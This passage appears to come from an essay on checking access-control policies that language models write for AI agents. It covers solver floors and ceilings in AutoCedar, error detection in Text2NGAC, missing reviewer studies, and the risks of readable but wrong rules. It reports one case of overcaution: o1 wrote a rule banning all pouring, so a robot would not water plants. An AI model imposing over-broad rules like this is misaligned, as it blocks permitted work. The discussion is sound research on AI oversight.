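Cedar's solver covers all possible requests at once, but it needs something to compare the policy with. AutoCedar provides floors and ceilings for this. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, such as band members downloading tracks that aren't under embargo. A ceiling limits what the policy may allow, for example by letting only band members and the producer download tracks. If a draft lets a fan download a track, the solver returns that request as a counterexample, and the model has to tighten the draft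 without changing the ceiling.

Software calculates the floors and ceilings from small statements that a reviewer has approved one at a time. The solver therefore proves only that the policy matches what the reviewer approved. If the reviewer had accepted "band member" as a role, the solver would have confirmed a policy that opens the album to every band. In the published run of the album example, the reviewer was a language model.

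When a model has translated a policy into Datalog, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. They also suggest searching for contradictory and redundant rules before deployment, although recursive rules can make that search incomplete.

Checks of form alone find few errors, because a well-formed policy can still give the wrong person access. The developers of Text2NGAC, an earlier translation system, put errors into correct policies and ran five automatic tests, one of which looked for rules that both allow and deny the same access. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies* reports that the tests caught 9.2% of the errors.

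None of these methods predicts what the agent will do with its permissions. A company has to run the agent to find out, preferably in a copy of its systems and many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same request.

### How well people read rules

All the checks leave some judgement to a person, but few researchers in this field have measured how good that judgement is. Wang, Li and Tian found that research on agent security pays very little attention to the limits of the people who configure and approve things, and they ran no user studies themselves. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly so that non-technical users could check the output, but didn't test whether such users can. The two small surveys of policy-aware agents asked whether explanations made sense and whether the software was easy to use, but someone who finds an explanation clear can still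 predict the next verdict wrongly.

A controlled study could give one group a policy in Rego, another the same policy in prose, and a third the prose with sample decisions. Participants would predict the verdicts on new requests and look for planted errors, such as a missing condition. Some should also decide whether to approve dozens of edits in a row, because people tire of repeated approval requests and begin to approve them without reading.

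### When a readable rule is wrong

A critic could argue that a readable but wrong rule is worse than an obscure one, because it gives people false assurance. An auditor who reads that only band members may download the album will probably approve the rule, whereas an obscure rule might have led the auditor to ask for a test. The risk is greater when a model writes both the rule and an English comment above it, since a busy reviewer may read only the comment.

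Defenders of external policies reply that people can find and fix an error in a written rule. When o1 banned all pouring, the researchers could read the rule and see why the robot wouldn't water plants. If the robot had learned to avoid pouring in training, they would have seen the same behaviour but not the reason for it. A written rule is also quicker to correct. AutoCedar records the source sentence behind each part of a policy, so when a requirement changes, people only have to review the parts that depend on it.

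The reply is right about repairing faulty rules but too optimistic about discovering them. A rule that is too strict usually gets noticed, because somebody can't do their work and complains. Nobody complains about a rule that is too permissive, so the musician might never learn that members of other bands had been downloading the album. Test requests that the policy must refuse can reveal some of these permissive rules. The musician should choose the requests, since a translator who misread "band member" would probably not think to test a drummer from another band.
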